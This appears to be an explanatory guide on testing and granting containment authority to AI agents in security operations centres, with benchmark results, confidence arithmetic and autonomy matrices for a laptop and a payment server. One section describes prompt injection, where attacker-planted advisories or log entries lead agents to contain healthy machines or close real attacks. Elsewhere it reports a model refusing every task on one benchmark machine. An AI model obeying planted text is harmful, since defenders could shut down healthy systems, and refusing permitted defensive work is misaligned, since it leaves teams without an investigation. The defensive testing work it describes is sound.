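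The total score is a poor guide to which model to deploy, and Barnes warns against using it for that decision. An agent gains a point for a correct containment and loses half a point for a wrong one, but loses nothing for letting an attack continue. The project's results page, OpenSec (2026), adds that the deduction stops at one point for each type of action, so a third wrong isolation loses only the 0.1 points deducted for any step. Of the four models in the paper, DeepSeek v3.2 had the highest total. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, although it made wrong containments in the fewest episodes. After Barnes trained a small model on this scoring, it made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes.

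Forty episodes is also a small sample. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 33 of 40 episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 93%. Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in 18 of 40, with an interval of about 29% to 62%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between those two models, but the order of the models between them is uncertain. Barnes's description of the evaluation set lists only 20 scenarios at the difficulty level used, so the 40 episodes may include repeats, which would increase the uncertainty.

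The settings may have made the models look worse than a finished product would. Replies were limited to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which could have encouraged the models to act. OpenSec is good evidence that a team cannot assume a model that detects attacks well will also show restraint, but its results only weakly indicate how often a particular product would make errors in a particular company.

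Newer models are much more capable, at least at attacking. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built. That test measures hacking, so it doesn't show how often these models would isolate the wrong machine. In OpenSec, the newer Sonnet 4.6 made a wrong containment in twice as many episodes as Sonnet 4.5.

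Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Google models, including Gemini 4, on alerts from a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A model that was free to close alerts closed 90% of the false positives it received, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. The danger here was too much restraint, and a model that dismissed attacks this way would still score well on a test that measured only false containment. Gemini 4 did better in a pipeline that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. It closed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated worlds, but it closed four in three new ones.

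### Evidence planted by the attacker

An agent investigating an attack has to read things the attacker wrote, such as emails, file names and some log entries. The attacker can use these to address the agent directly or to plant false evidence. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and every OpenSec scenario includes it.

Crude commands to ignore previous instructions worked in at most 7.5% of episodes for any model. Text that looked like the SOC's own material, such as a fake security advisory or a forged log entry, worked more often. The four models in Barnes's paper used details from such text in 15% to 25% of episodes, and Opus 4.6 did so in 45%.

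These rates probably overstate the harm. OpenSec records a violation whenever a planted detail appears in a tool request, which could include a log search for a planted domain name. Looking up a suspicious name is normal investigative work. Blocking or isolating something because of it is far more serious, since an attacker could then trick the defender into shutting down a healthy server.

Planted text can also lead an agent to do nothing. In Canale's simulation, the model closed more alerts about real attacks when attacker-controlled fields contained cover stories. A team can measure both effects by running the same case with and without misleading text and checking whether the agent's containment decision changes.

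### SecRespond and incomplete responses

An agent can contain the right machine and still leave the intruder a way back. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with disk copies from 10 cloud machines that the researchers had attacked. Each agent also received the alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to work out what had happened and write a plan to fix it.

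Only 30% to 40% of the attack steps had triggered alerts. The rest left traces on the disk that an agent would find only by looking for them. Security experts divided the 10 cases into 280 checkpoints, such as finding a particular malicious file. At each checkpoint an agent could earn up to three points for detection and two for its plan.

None of the 23 models fully solved any machine. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 72.4%, the average of 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.5, which scored 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on planning. The plans usually began with a correct step, such as ending a malicious process, but left out later ones, such as changing stolen passwords or checking that the business service still worked.

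The models were also worse at finding the mechanisms that let an intruder keep access after a restart or clean-up, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls malware. They averaged 58.8% on these, against 75.4% on malicious files, processes and network addresses. Missing these mechanisms is the same mistake as isolating one machine and ending the search, and an agent could make it even if it always chose the right first action.

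Opus 4.7 leads only because its average excludes one of the 10 machines. Its safety training led it to refuse every attempt on that machine, and Wang and colleagues averaged its results over the other nine. If the refused machine counted as zero, Opus 4.7's overall result would fall to about 65%, and Claude Opus 4.6 would lead with 68%. In a real incident, a refusal leaves the team without an investigation, so a local test should count it as a failure.

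Written procedures helped, though not always. Wang and colleagues gave some models general investigation routines and report templates from a working response team, but no answers. GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%, while GLM-5.1's detection fell by 12 percentage points on another, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had covered the categories in the routine.

The grading seems sound, since three language models scored the reports and their scores closely matched those of a security expert who graded a sample without seeing the models' scores. But SecRespond grades written plans for machines that nobody was using. A high score therefore shows that an agent knows what a complete response involves, but does not show that it can carry one out without interrupting the business.

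### People and agent together: the NATO trial

These tests all examine an agent working alone, but in a SOC it will work with analysts. They could save time with an agent that has a modest score, or be distracted at the wrong moment by one that has a high score. NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia included a rare randomised trial of analysts working with an agent.

In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) gave a prototype defence agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. None of the teams knew the network beforehand, and each had to keep its systems and a simulated power grid running while disrupting the other teams. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which developed it, the agent collected data, mapped how attacks, network traffic and systems were related, and advised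 its users on what to do next.

The researchers measured how long systems stayed up and asked the teams for their assessments. According to Argonne, all six teams kept their grids online, so that result could not show whether the agent helped. Blakely and colleagues concluded that the prototype's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work.

Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret with so few teams. There are 20 ways to choose three teams from six, so a useless agent would have a one in 20 chance of being given to the three best teams. The teams were also attacking one another, so a strong attack by one could lower another's result. Participants' own reports are weak evidence when they know whether they have the new tool.

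A SOC can run a more informative trial by randomly assigning many incidents rather than a few teams. Analysts handle half of the simulated attacks with the agent and half without it, and the team compares the time to correct containment and the number of false containments. The cases must be hard enough that some responses fail, unlike in the NATO trial, where everyone succeeded.

### Replaying the team's own incidents

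Published tests can help a team choose a model, but they don't cover the team's own systems or habits. The team can build a local test from closed incidents and a larger number of alerts that proved harmless. For each case, the team needs to agree which machines or accounts, if any, the agent should contain based on the evidence available at the time.

Cai and colleagues' design for SOC-bench offers useful rules for testing an agent's judgement. It draws on the 2021 ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and its tasks cover early detection, examination of damaged files, data theft, identification of the attacker's methods, and containment. The agent sees only what the SOC would have seen, including late alerts and incomplete logs, and gets no hints about how the tasks connect. In the detection task, it must report at regular intervals, such as every 30 minutes, and cite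 evidence for each conclusion.

Cai and colleagues want graders to judge only the outcome, because an AI system might find a better method than people use. Barnes measures whether an agent checked the evidence before it acted. A team about to grant authority should record both the outcome and whether the agent checked, because an agent that isolates the right machine without looking it up may take the same shortcut on another machine and get it wrong.

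Old records can reveal the answer, so the team needs to remove analysts' closing notes and any log entries from after the moment of decision. Live lookups cause a similar problem, since a reputation service may now list an address that nobody had reported at the time. Using saved results from the original investigation avoids this.

Begimher and colleagues had one engineer label each case and another review it, and the two disagreed on about 8% of cases. A local team should expect at least as much disagreement, because real incidents are less tidy than simulated ones. The team can report disputed cases separately instead of forcing a single label on them.

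The team must keep some incidents out of the set it uses to tune the agent. Canale's complete pipeline found 57% of attacks in fresh simulations, but only 17% when the attack types had not been used for tuning. An agent that performs well on last year's incidents may have instructions that fit only those incidents.

It also helps to run two trivial agents on the same cases, one that never acts and one that isolates every machine named in an alert. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a do-nothing agent exposed a fault in the test by performing very well against a simulated attacker that was also doing nothing. The researchers also found that one machine had run without monitoring software throughout, so the defenders could not see what happened on it.

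A replay cannot react to the agent. If the agent isolates a laptop at 10:05, the old logs will still show the intruder using that laptop at 10:10. Replays are therefore best for judging the first containment decision. To test what happens next, the team needs a laboratory network where attacks run live.

Security products can distort such a laboratory test. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran simulated attacks on eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender. In early trials, Defender automatically isolated machines and locked accounts before the attack had produced useful data. Testers have to record which system took each action, or they may credit the agent with the security product's containment.

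### Running the agent with its actions disabled

After the replays, the agent can work on live alerts with its containment tools disconnected. The builders replace each tool with a stand-in that records the request and changes nothing. They also remove the permissions those tools used from the agent's login, because an instruction not to act works only if the model follows it.

The record should show what the agent wanted to contain, when, and what evidence it had gathered by then. If the stand-in reports success, the agent may later see traffic from a machine it believes is isolated and draw the wrong conclusion. Later requests in the same incident are therefore less reliable than the agent's first.

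Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft's advice to run new security policies in audit mode, which logs what a policy would have blocked, for 30 days before enforcing them. Thirty days is a sensible minimum for testing an agent too, because it includes one payroll run and one month-end close, when unusual but legitimate activity is common. It will still miss annual events such as an audit or a seasonal sale.

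During this period, analysts should decide what to do before they see the agent's request, unlike those at the university SOC, who read the agent's draft first. When an analyst and the agent disagree, a senior colleague can settle the case using any evidence that has emerged since.

The team then counts several kinds of result for each class of asset:

| What to count | Compared with | What it reveals |
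|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases in which the agent asked to contain something | All harmless cases | How often it would interrupt work for no reason |
| Attacks in which it asked for no containment | All attacks that needed containment | How often it would let an intruder continue |
| Requests aimed at the wrong machine or account | All requests during real attacks | How much unnecessary disruption comes with a correct response |
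| Requests made without looking up the target | All requests | How far it relies on assumptions |
| Refusals, crashes and runs that exceeded the time limit | All cases | How often analysts would have to start again |

Combining these into one score would hide the difference between an agent that acts too much and one that acts too little. Laptop and server results should also stay separate, since laptops will make up most cases and a good average could hide repeated mistakes on a few expensive servers.

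### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes no false containments in *n* harmless cases. Its true error rate is probably not zero, because a rare error may simply not have occurred yet. If the true rate is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the upper 95% bound:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

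If the agent makes no errors in n test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is 1% after 300 clean cases and about 7.5% after 40, and the team would need 3,000 clean cases to lower it to 0.1%. A single error in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the asset. If the firm sees 200 laptop alerts a day, a 1% rate means two false isolations a day. At £400 each, the estimate for FIN-23, they cost £800. If servers like PAY-2 produce 100 harmless alerts a year, the same rate means one false isolation a year, costing £300,000. Few firms have 300 past alerts on their payment servers, so a test on them may never be large enough to rule out an expensive error rate.

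The rate of missed attacks is harder to put an upper limit on, because real attacks are rare. If a firm replays 20 past intrusions and the agent catches them all, the firm can conclude only that the miss rate is probably below about 15%. The firm can add laboratory attacks to the test, provided they differ enough from one another.

The formula also assumes that each case gives new information. Three hundred alerts from a single detection rule, such as the tunnelling rule at the university SOC, would mostly show how the agent handles one situation. The 794 cases in SIR-Bench come from 129 patterns, so for some purposes the effective sample is nearer 129. Running the same case 10 times shows whether the agent is consistent, but the 10 runs still count as one case.

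### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. In OpenSec, upgrading from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of episodes with a wrong containment from 45% to 92.5%. Upgrades did not always help in SecRespond either, where Kimi K2.6 scored 43.0% for planning and the older K2.5 scored 50.7%.

Smaller changes, such as new instructions, can also matter. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues let analysts write their own instructions for the agent, which set the order of its searches and when it should drop a line of inquiry. Analysts kept several versions and switched between them. That worked well with read-only tools, but if the agent could isolate machines, each version would need its own test.

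A supplier may update the model behind its product without changing the product's name. The contract should require notice of such updates, and the team can also run a small fixed set of cases every day to detect them. Thirty cases would not detect a rise in errors from 1% to 2%, but they would probably reveal a change as large as the one between the two Sonnet versions.

For a full retest, the old and new agents work through the same cases, and analysts examine those on which they differ. The test set also needs new incidents each time, because repeatedly adjusting an agent to the same cases will eventually overfit it to them. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a testing process for autonomous cyber defence of military platforms that also relies on repeated evaluation and an updated list of risks. Until the new version passes, the team keeps the old one in service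 or disconnects the containment tools again.

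## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

Once the agent has passed its tests on laptops, the manufacturing firm can reconnect the tool that isolates them. The firm still has to decide whether the agent may use that tool at 2 a.m. without asking, or only after an analyst agrees. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) distinguishes authority, the actions open to an agent, from autonomy, its freedom to take them without a person's involvement.

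A proposal from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, separates an agent's authority from its autonomy because a single scale does not clearly distinguish agents that have much of one and little of the other. An agent that can isolate any server but must always ask first has wide authority and little autonomy. The university SOC's agent had little authority and much autonomy, because it chose every search itself but could not change anything. The separation also lets a team add actions and loosen supervision independently.

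### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of autonomy dates from 1978, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied how people might operate undersea vehicles remotely. The table applies a later wording of their ten levels to isolating the laptop FIN-23.

| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst does everything |
| 2 | The software lists all the options |
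| 3 | The software narrows them to a few |
| 4 | The software recommends one |
| 5 | The software isolates the laptop if the analyst approves |
| 6 | The software isolates the laptop unless the analyst objects within a set time |
| 7 | The software isolates the laptop, then always tells the analyst |
| 8 | The software isolates the laptop and tells the analyst only if asked |
| 9 | The software isolates the laptop and also determines whether to tell the analyst |
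| 10 | The software decides and acts without regard to the analyst |

If nobody answers, the laptop stays connected at level 5, but the agent isolates it at level 6. This difference hardly matters in a SOC with an analyst at every desk, but at night it determines whether the laptop is isolated.

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens argued that a single number can't describe how automated a system is, because designers can automate four separate functions to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The university agent gathered and analysed nearly all the information itself and recommended an action, but carried out none. A script that quarantines known malware does little analysis but acts at once.

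Automating the later functions makes oversight harder for the people who remain responsible. Hauptman (2025), in *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure*, warns that people lose track of what an AI system is doing as it works more independently, which makes them slower to notice and correct its errors. Too little autonomy is also a problem, because constant supervision can add to the workload the agent was supposed to reduce.

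### Permission schemes published in 2026

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system with three tiers of permission. In the first, the agent reads logs and queries security tools freely. In the second, it takes reversible containment steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after another language model has checked the evidence. In the third, a person must approve each step that the paper calls irreversible, such as disconnecting a host or shutting down a network segment. The agent also writes a script to reverse each action it proposes, and the system tries the action on a simulated copy of the network to see what else would fail.

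The labels "reversible" and "irreversible" are a poor guide to what a team can undo. Vallabhaneni and colleagues class disconnecting a host as irreversible, though a team can reconnect it, and cutting a session as reversible, though a team cannot restore it. The tiers make more sense as a rough ranking of harm. The paper is also inconsistent about the second tier, because elsewhere it requires a person to approve every infrastructure change. A team that copied the design would have to choose between the two rules.

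Their tests measured detection and speed rather than the effect of the tiers. On eight days of login records not used in training, 91% of the system's attack verdicts were right, and it found 87% of the labelled attack events. Recommendations reached the analyst's screen in a median of 6.3 seconds, so nearly all the delay in a real response would come from waiting for the analyst.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about small actions. Its design for financial firms lets the agent work alone only on tasks such as triage and looking up suspicious addresses. Reversible containment needs an analyst's countersignature. Containment with side effects, or any action that affects customers, needs a named person's approval and a recorded reason. In one example, the agent finds, with a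 confidence of 0.71, that someone is probably impersonating a client to request a €184,000 transfer. It must wait for a countersignature before holding the payment, even though the hold is reversible.

The design enforces authority well. Each task carries a record of the tools it may use and the time its permission expires, and ordinary software checks that record before every tool call. Parts of the system can narrow the permission but never widen it. The control on autonomy is weaker because the main agent assigns the approval tier itself, using the type of action, the severity, its own confidence and how reversible the action is. An attacker who planted text that made an incident look minor might also lower the level of approval required. A fixed table that maps each action and asset to a tier would remove this weakness. Fatouros and colleagues rely on further checks to catch planted text,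 and they have not yet tested the design.

AgentSOC, the prototype that scores containment value against business impact, sends plans to analysts when their projected impact exceeds a single cut-off and lets the rest proceed to automatic execution. The cut-off is essential because the score alone would rarely stop the agent from taking a disruptive action. Suppose isolating a payment server had the same containment value as isolating the workstation in Roy and Singh's test, 0.92, and the worst possible impact, 1.0. Isolating the server would still score 0.344 (0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 1.0), more than three times the 0.105 for monitoring alone. Roy and Singh ran the prototype's responses only in dry-run mode, which logs actions without carrying them out.

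Zeltser's matrix is a way for a team to write its own rules, with one row per workflow. Zeltser asks for a row wherever an AI system takes actions whose mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse, even if a person still approves each one. Beside the workflow's name, the row records five decisions:

- **Autonomy:** how independently the agent may take each kind of action.
- **Accountable person:** who answers for what it does.
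- **Gate:** where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action.
- **Residual risk:** the harm that could still happen, and the safeguard that limits it.
- **Reevaluation trigger:** the events that reopen the decision, and the date the row expires.

The autonomy column has five levels, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. At Manual, a person does all the work. At Advisory, the agent recommends and a person acts. At Supervised, the agent acts after a person approves. At Conditional, the agent acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions. At Independent, the agent acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser calls the move from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because the agent then no longer needs approval for each action.

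The summary also sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. These classes suit the matrix's main example, an agent that removes phishing emails, better than they suit containment. Isolating FIN-23 costs £400 and isolating the payment server PAY-2 costs £300,000, yet both count as writing. A containment team therefore needs to set the agent's autonomy for each combination of action and asset.

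For each action, Zeltser weighs how far a mistake would spread against how quickly someone could reverse it. A team can often give an agent more autonomy by changing the action. If the phishing agent moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any legitimate ones, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

The schemes give different answers for the same three actions:

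| Action | Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Fatouros and colleagues | Roy and Singh | Zeltser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email | Agent alone, after a second model checks the evidence | Analyst countersigns | Agent alone if projected impact is low | Agent alone if the message is easy to restore |
| Isolate FIN-23 | A person approves | Analyst countersigns | Probably the agent alone, given the low impact | Agent alone if release is fast enough |
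| Isolate PAY-2 | A person approves | Named person approves and records a reason | Analyst decides | A person approves |

The schemes agree about the payment server but disagree about the laptop, FIN-23, which is the more common case. The two that require human approval for the laptop do not include the cost of the interruption. Once the firm knows that a mistake costs £400, it has less reason to follow those two.

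### What deployed products already do unasked

Many firms have already granted this kind of autonomy by buying security software. Microsoft's documentation for Defender describes automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services and contains what it identifies as the attacker's foothold. It can block communication with a suspicious device, disable a user's account, or stop a compromised account from reaching protected machines without disabling the account everywhere. A preview feature isolates a device from the network for a limited time. No analyst approves these actions first, but the security team can undo all of them.

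The feature uses several kinds of machine-learning model, including small language models, and acts only when its confidence is high. Microsoft reports that this confidence is 99% or higher for containment actions, based on its own production data. This figure is precision, the share of detections that were real attacks, so it does not show how many attacks the feature misses.

The 99% figure covers many customers and detectors, and unusual servers may account for little of the data, so it may not apply to PAY-2. If it did, automatic isolation would be easy to justify, since even the firm's strictest threshold for that server was 56%. The firm can review every automatic containment in its own records, although there may be only a handful.

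Firms can exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection, and warns in its instructions for exclusions that excluding a group of devices also affects automated investigation and response. The firm would probably do better to leave the feature on for PAY-2, unless its own records show errors on similar servers.

Defender also changes which cases the agent handles. If Defender contains the clearest attacks first, a larger share of the agent's cases will be ambiguous, and its error rate may be higher than in tests that included the easy ones. The firm therefore needs to test the agent with Defender switched on.

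Other products let the customer choose how much the agent may do alone. D3 Security, which sells a response platform, describes four modes. One runs only fixed rules. In the AI-Assisted mode, the platform investigates and recommends a plan, and a person approves each response action before it runs. In the AI-Led mode, only consequential and high-risk commands need approval, and in the Autonomous mode, the platform handles the whole response within preset limits. Each command also has a risk tag that determines whether it needs approval, so a customer could let the platform isolate laptops but leave servers to analysts.

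A team's first matrix can simply record the authority its products already have. Many organisations would be writing this down for the first time. In a SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy.

### When approval is worth the wait

The argument for wider autonomy is that an agent can act quickly and when no analyst is on duty. A SOC that works ten hours a day on weekdays leaves about 70% of the week uncovered. An on-call analyst who takes 40 minutes to wake up, log in and read the evidence will be too late to stop an intruder with an average breakout time.

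Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the analyst would prevent. Let *W* be the additional harm an intruder does during the wait, and let *c* be the share of false containments that the analyst would stop. As before, *p* is the probability of compromise and *D* is the disruption cost. Waiting costs *p* × *W* on average and saves (1 − *p*) × *c* × *D*. The agent should act alone when

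*pW* > (1 − *p*)*cD*, or equivalently *p* > *cD*/(*W* + *cD*).

Suppose an intruder does 5% of the avoidable damage in the first 5 minutes, 20% within 15 minutes and 50% within 40, and that the analyst stops 80% of false containments. With the earlier costs for the two machines, acting alone becomes cheaper at these probabilities:

| Action | Analyst answers in 5 minutes | In 15 minutes | In 40 minutes |
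|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate FIN-23 | 3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Block PAY-2's outgoing traffic except to the bank | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Isolate PAY-2 with no block in place | 76% | 44% | 24% |
| Isolate PAY-2 after the block | 90% | 69% | 56% |

The formula gives 47% for the last cell, but after the block, isolation is not worth its cost below 56%, however long the wait.

For FIN-23, asking is rarely worthwhile, even during the day. If *p* is 10% and the wait is 40 minutes, waiting costs £10,000 on average and saves less than £300. A mistaken isolation may cost less than £400 at night, because nobody is using the laptop.

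PAY-2 is a harder case. If the agent is 40% sure and the analyst needs 40 minutes, isolating the server at once is cheaper than waiting. If the firm allowed only full isolation, it would have to risk a £300,000 mistake or accept a long delay. With a partial block, the agent can instead act immediately, at a cost of £20,000 if the suspicion is wrong, and then ask for permission to isolate the server. If an on-call analyst answers within 15 minutes, asking is the better option until the agent is more than 69% sure.

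These results depend on *c*, which few teams have measured. An analyst who approves every request has a *c* of zero, so the approval step delays correct actions without preventing mistakes. Analysts are more likely to approve everything when they receive more requests, so a team gets more protection from requiring approval for only a few disruptive or hard-to-reverse actions than from requiring it for every action.

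### What practitioners expect and fear

The 25 practitioners from 17 organisations interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* disagreed about automatic response. One analyst thought automated actions were too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Security chiefs said the volume of alerts left them no choice but to automate. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model to triage alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

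Most participants still wanted a person to check the model's output before it took effect, and only a minority would trust a model to decide alone. Their objections were based partly on experience. One SOC manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the company's schedule and classified large encrypted transfers at night as suspicious. An agent that could act on those alerts would interrupt the backups every night, when fewer people were around to notice. The manager also worried that a wrong containment could isolate a critical server or block a legitimate partner.

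Almost all the participants rated over-reliance as the most serious risk. The manager said that people might find the tool reliable, skip one review, and then skip more until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. Over-reliance is as much a danger when the agent needs approval as when it acts alone. A firm may formally require an analyst's approval but have a *c* close to zero in practice, and it would learn this only by checking how often analysts refuse a bad request.

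A majority also wanted models to lean towards false positives, and one red-team member, who tests defences by attacking them, said "it's better to overreact". That advice suits a model that sends its warnings to a person. A model that can isolate machines itself would also isolate some that aren't compromised, which may be acceptable for laptops but not for PAY-2.

The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some opinions concern models much weaker than current ones. Better models may make fewer technical errors, but they still cannot take account of a firm's backup schedule unless someone gives them access to it. All the participants had experience with language models and volunteered for the study, so SOC staff in general may be more sceptical.

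### Changing autonomy during an incident

A level of autonomy that suits one stage of a response may not suit another. In *Adapt and Overcome* (2023), Hauptman and three colleagues surveyed 103 participants using ten short scenarios in which an AI teammate worked at various levels of autonomy during incident response, then interviewed 22 of them. The results suggested setting autonomy separately for each cycle of work, according to how formal the team's procedures are and how predictable its tasks are.

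In the manufacturing firm, the first minutes of an incident on an office laptop are fairly predictable, so the agent can isolate the laptop alone when the playbook calls for it. The work becomes less predictable after the team discovers an intruder on several servers. The intruder may react to each containment, and analysts may be deliberately watching one machine to learn where else the intruder has been, so the agent should ask before isolating anything connected to the incident. During recovery, checking rebuilt machines against a list is predictable again, and the agent can do it alone, but a person decides which ones to reconnect.

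The study measured people's opinions of these arrangements and did not test whether the arrangements contained attacks faster. Hauptman cites an experiment by other researchers in which performance rose sharply when teams could change an agent's autonomy, but also notes that most research on such teams was done in games or other low-risk settings. The evidence justifies different rules for different stages, but does not show exactly where the boundaries belong.

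Predictability can also conflict with urgency. If ransomware is spreading through the network, the situation is unpredictable and delay increases the damage. The firm can let the agent take small actions alone, such as blocking a laptop's traffic, and require approval for actions that could interfere with the analysts' plan.

### Matrix rows for the laptop and the payment server

The firm can now fill in a row for each machine. The rows appear as columns here, and the limits are examples based on the firm's invented costs. A real row would name people instead of job titles.

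| Decision | FIN-23 | PAY-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Contain a suspected intrusion on a finance laptop | Contain a suspected intrusion on the payment server |
| Autonomy | Read logs: Independent. Isolate the laptop: Conditional. Disable the user's account: Supervised. Reconnect the laptop: Manual | Read logs: Independent. Block outgoing traffic except to the bank: Conditional. Isolate the server: Supervised. Reconnect it: Manual |
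| Evidence needed to act alone | Two independent sources, at least one about the laptop itself, and a probability of at least 10% | Two independent sources, at least one about the server itself, and a probability of at least 25% in staffed hours or 10% otherwise |
| Limit on number | Ten laptops isolated at once across the firm, including three in finance | One block at a time |
| Limit on hours | Any hour, but only one finance laptop at a time in the two days before payday | Any hour; a manager must renew or lift the block after four hours |
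| Limit on assets | Office laptops only, excluding administrators' laptops | PAY-2 only, and no other payment system |
| Accountable person | SOC manager | Head of payments |
| Gate | An analyst reviews each isolation within an hour, or by 8 a.m. if it happens overnight | An on-call analyst decides on full isolation within 15 minutes |
| Residual risk | The intruder uses a stolen password elsewhere; an analyst checks the account during the review | The intruder continues inside the network; the agent alerts the on-call analyst as soon as it applies the block |
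| Events that reopen the grant | More than 14 false isolations in a week, a missed attack, or a change to the model, instructions or tools | Any false block, a missed attack, a new connection to the server, or a change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Expiry | 90 days | 90 days, or the start of the peak sales season if sooner |

The evidence rule combines two earlier findings. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require evidence from at least two sources before their system reaches a verdict, and many containments in OpenSec happened without first checking the target. The 10% threshold for FIN-23 is higher than the calculation requires because acting on weaker suspicions would quickly use up the limit of ten laptops.

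That limit protects the firm from a faulty detection rule. In the earlier example of 300 wrongly flagged laptops, the agent would isolate only ten, at a cost of about £4,000, and technicians could release them all within half an hour. Laptops that Defender has isolated should also count towards the limit, because the same technicians have to deal with them.

The limit could also stop the agent during a real outbreak, when it might need to isolate 50 laptops, so reaching the limit should alert a manager who has the authority to raise it. Waiting for the manager would slow the response in a rare emergency, but the limit protects against a more common error. A firm that has suffered a fast-spreading attack might reasonably choose a higher limit.

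If the analyst needed 15 minutes, the calculation for PAY-2 would let the agent isolate the server alone when it was more than 69% sure. The row forbids this because the firm has too few past alerts on payment servers to know whether the agent's stated confidence of 70% is accurate. Defender can still isolate the server under its own rules, so that permission needs a separate row.

The figure of 14 false isolations a week assumes roughly 1,400 laptop alerts and a 1% error rate, the highest rate consistent with a test that found no errors in 300 cases. PAY-2 produces far fewer alerts, so the firm reviews the agent's permission to act alone there after a single mistake. Zeltser suggests a similar rule for the phishing agent, which could lose its autonomy after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter.

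A new agent can start at Supervised for both machines, and the firm can move laptop isolation to Conditional when the record supports it.

Software should enforce all of these limits, even if the agent's instructions also state them. The software that runs the isolation tool has to check the asset list, count the machines already isolated and refuse an eleventh, whatever the model requests. The agent's login should also have no permission to edit the matrix or the settings that enforce it. Otherwise, an intruder who misled the agent could use that permission to expand the agent's authority.

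## Keeping one record of progress that analysts and agents share

Under the matrix row for PAY-2, the agent may block most of the server's outgoing traffic alone, and an on-call analyst then has 15 minutes to decide whether to isolate the server. The analyst starts out knowing nothing about the incident, and the agent keeps investigating while the analyst reads, so both need to work from the same progress record.

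### Why chats and tool logs are poor accounts

Most teams already have a chat channel for responders and a log of the agent's tool calls. Both are chronological, so a reader has to work out which earlier entries still hold.

Laura Maguire, who studies how engineers respond to outages, describes a typical case in a 2019 ACM Queue article. An online service began returning errors at 9:22 a.m. In less than seven minutes, responders proposed eight explanations and discarded five. Within ten minutes, ten people were working on the problem and had asked the support teams of three other services for help. An engineer joining then needed to know which explanations remained, but could find out only by scrolling through the channel or asking someone.

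Asking for updates interrupts the people who know most about the incident. Maguire calls the extra mental effort of working together a coordination cost. To bring in one more person, responders have to work out which skill is missing, find someone who has it, wait for a reply, arrange access and prepare an update. Nobody notices this work on a quiet day. During an attack, if five people each need a three-minute briefing from the analyst handling PAY-2, the analyst loses 15 minutes, about half the average breakout time.

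Responders often move to a private channel to escape the interruptions, but everyone else then loses sight of their progress. Maguire advises against banning these channels, because people need somewhere to think. The team should instead make it easy for a small group to report its results to everyone else. Appointing an incident commander doesn't solve the problem either, because the commander has to follow the technical details while directing people, and becomes a bottleneck in a fast incident.

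Maguire's evidence comes from outages, in which nobody is trying to outwit the responders. An intruder with a stolen administrator account might be able to read the chat channel or edit a shared document. The team should therefore keep its record on a system that the firm's ordinary administrator accounts cannot access.

Chat suits one analyst with one question. Singh and colleagues found that analysts used GPT-4 mainly to make sense of evidence and build up context, and an analyst working alone can remember where the investigation stands. Several people working with an agent cannot rely on one person's memory. In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, a design framework from Microsoft Research Asia, Wang and Lu (2025) argue that chat flattens the structure of a task into a conversation and leaves users to track progress themselves. They also criticize agents that plan their own work, because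 users can rarely see the reasons for a decision or revise a step midway.

A tool log has the same weakness. It might show that the agent searched PAY-2's login records at 2:12 a.m., but not which explanation the search was meant to test, or whether the agent has since dropped that explanation. The team still needs the log as evidence, so nobody should be able to edit it. The progress record must be a separate document because it has to change as the team's understanding changes.

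### What analysts and agents need from each other

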